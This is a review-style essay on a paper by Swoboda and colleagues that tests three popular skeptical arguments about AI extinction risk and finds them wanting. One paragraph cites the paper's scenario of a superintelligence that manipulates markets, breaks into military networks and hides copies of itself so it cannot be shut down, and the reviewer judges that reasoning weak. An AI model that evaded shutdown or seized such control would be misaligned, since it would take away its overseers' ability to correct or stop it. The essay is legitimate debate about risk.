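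One reader said a good critic would know the arguments in *Superintelligence*, expect replies, and take the problem as seriously as we would if aliens were due to arrive in 30 years. The first two requirements are fair, but the third would exclude people who have concluded that AI poses no such threat. Another reader, who sometimes wrote skeptical pieces, said it was frustratingly hard to get anyone to criticize them.

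Philosophers and AI researchers have since written much more careful criticism, but a lot of the skepticism that reaches the public still comes from interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda and colleagues took three popular arguments from these sources, set out their premises, and concluded that all three fall short.

The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. California's governor, for example, vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks but signed others on deepfakes. They acknowledge that a few examples like this can't rule out some distraction. But a true warning can also distract people, so the argument wouldn't show that the risk is small even if it were sound.

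The second argument is that AI could threaten our existence only through human failings such as recklessness or malice, which we already have reasons to reduce, so we needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues have a good reply. If every careless decision counts as a human failing, the premise is true of almost any technological disaster and doesn't help us decide what to do. To find out which failings matter most, we may have to study the scenarios we would ignore if we accepted the argument.

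The third argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decide not to build it, keep it away from weapons, or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people might not recognize a dangerous system before they build it, and that competing companies might not agree to stop. They point out that no leading AI lab joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. That is some evidence about competitive pressure, though we can't infer from it what companies would do after a serious accident.

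Their case for doubting that people could stop a superintelligence once it was built is weaker. They start from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They infer that it could manipulate markets, break into military networks and hide copies of itself before anyone turned it off. They say little about how difficult this would be, or how much better than people the machine would have to be to do it. This is no more rigorous than the similar reasoning in Bostrom that critics of the classical arguments object to.

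Swoboda and colleagues say they aren't trying to represent any particular critic's views accurately, and that they chose the arguments they believed were most popular. Their paper therefore doesn't tell us much about the best objections. For example, they cite Thorstad for a blog post about distraction, not for his work on instrumental convergence.
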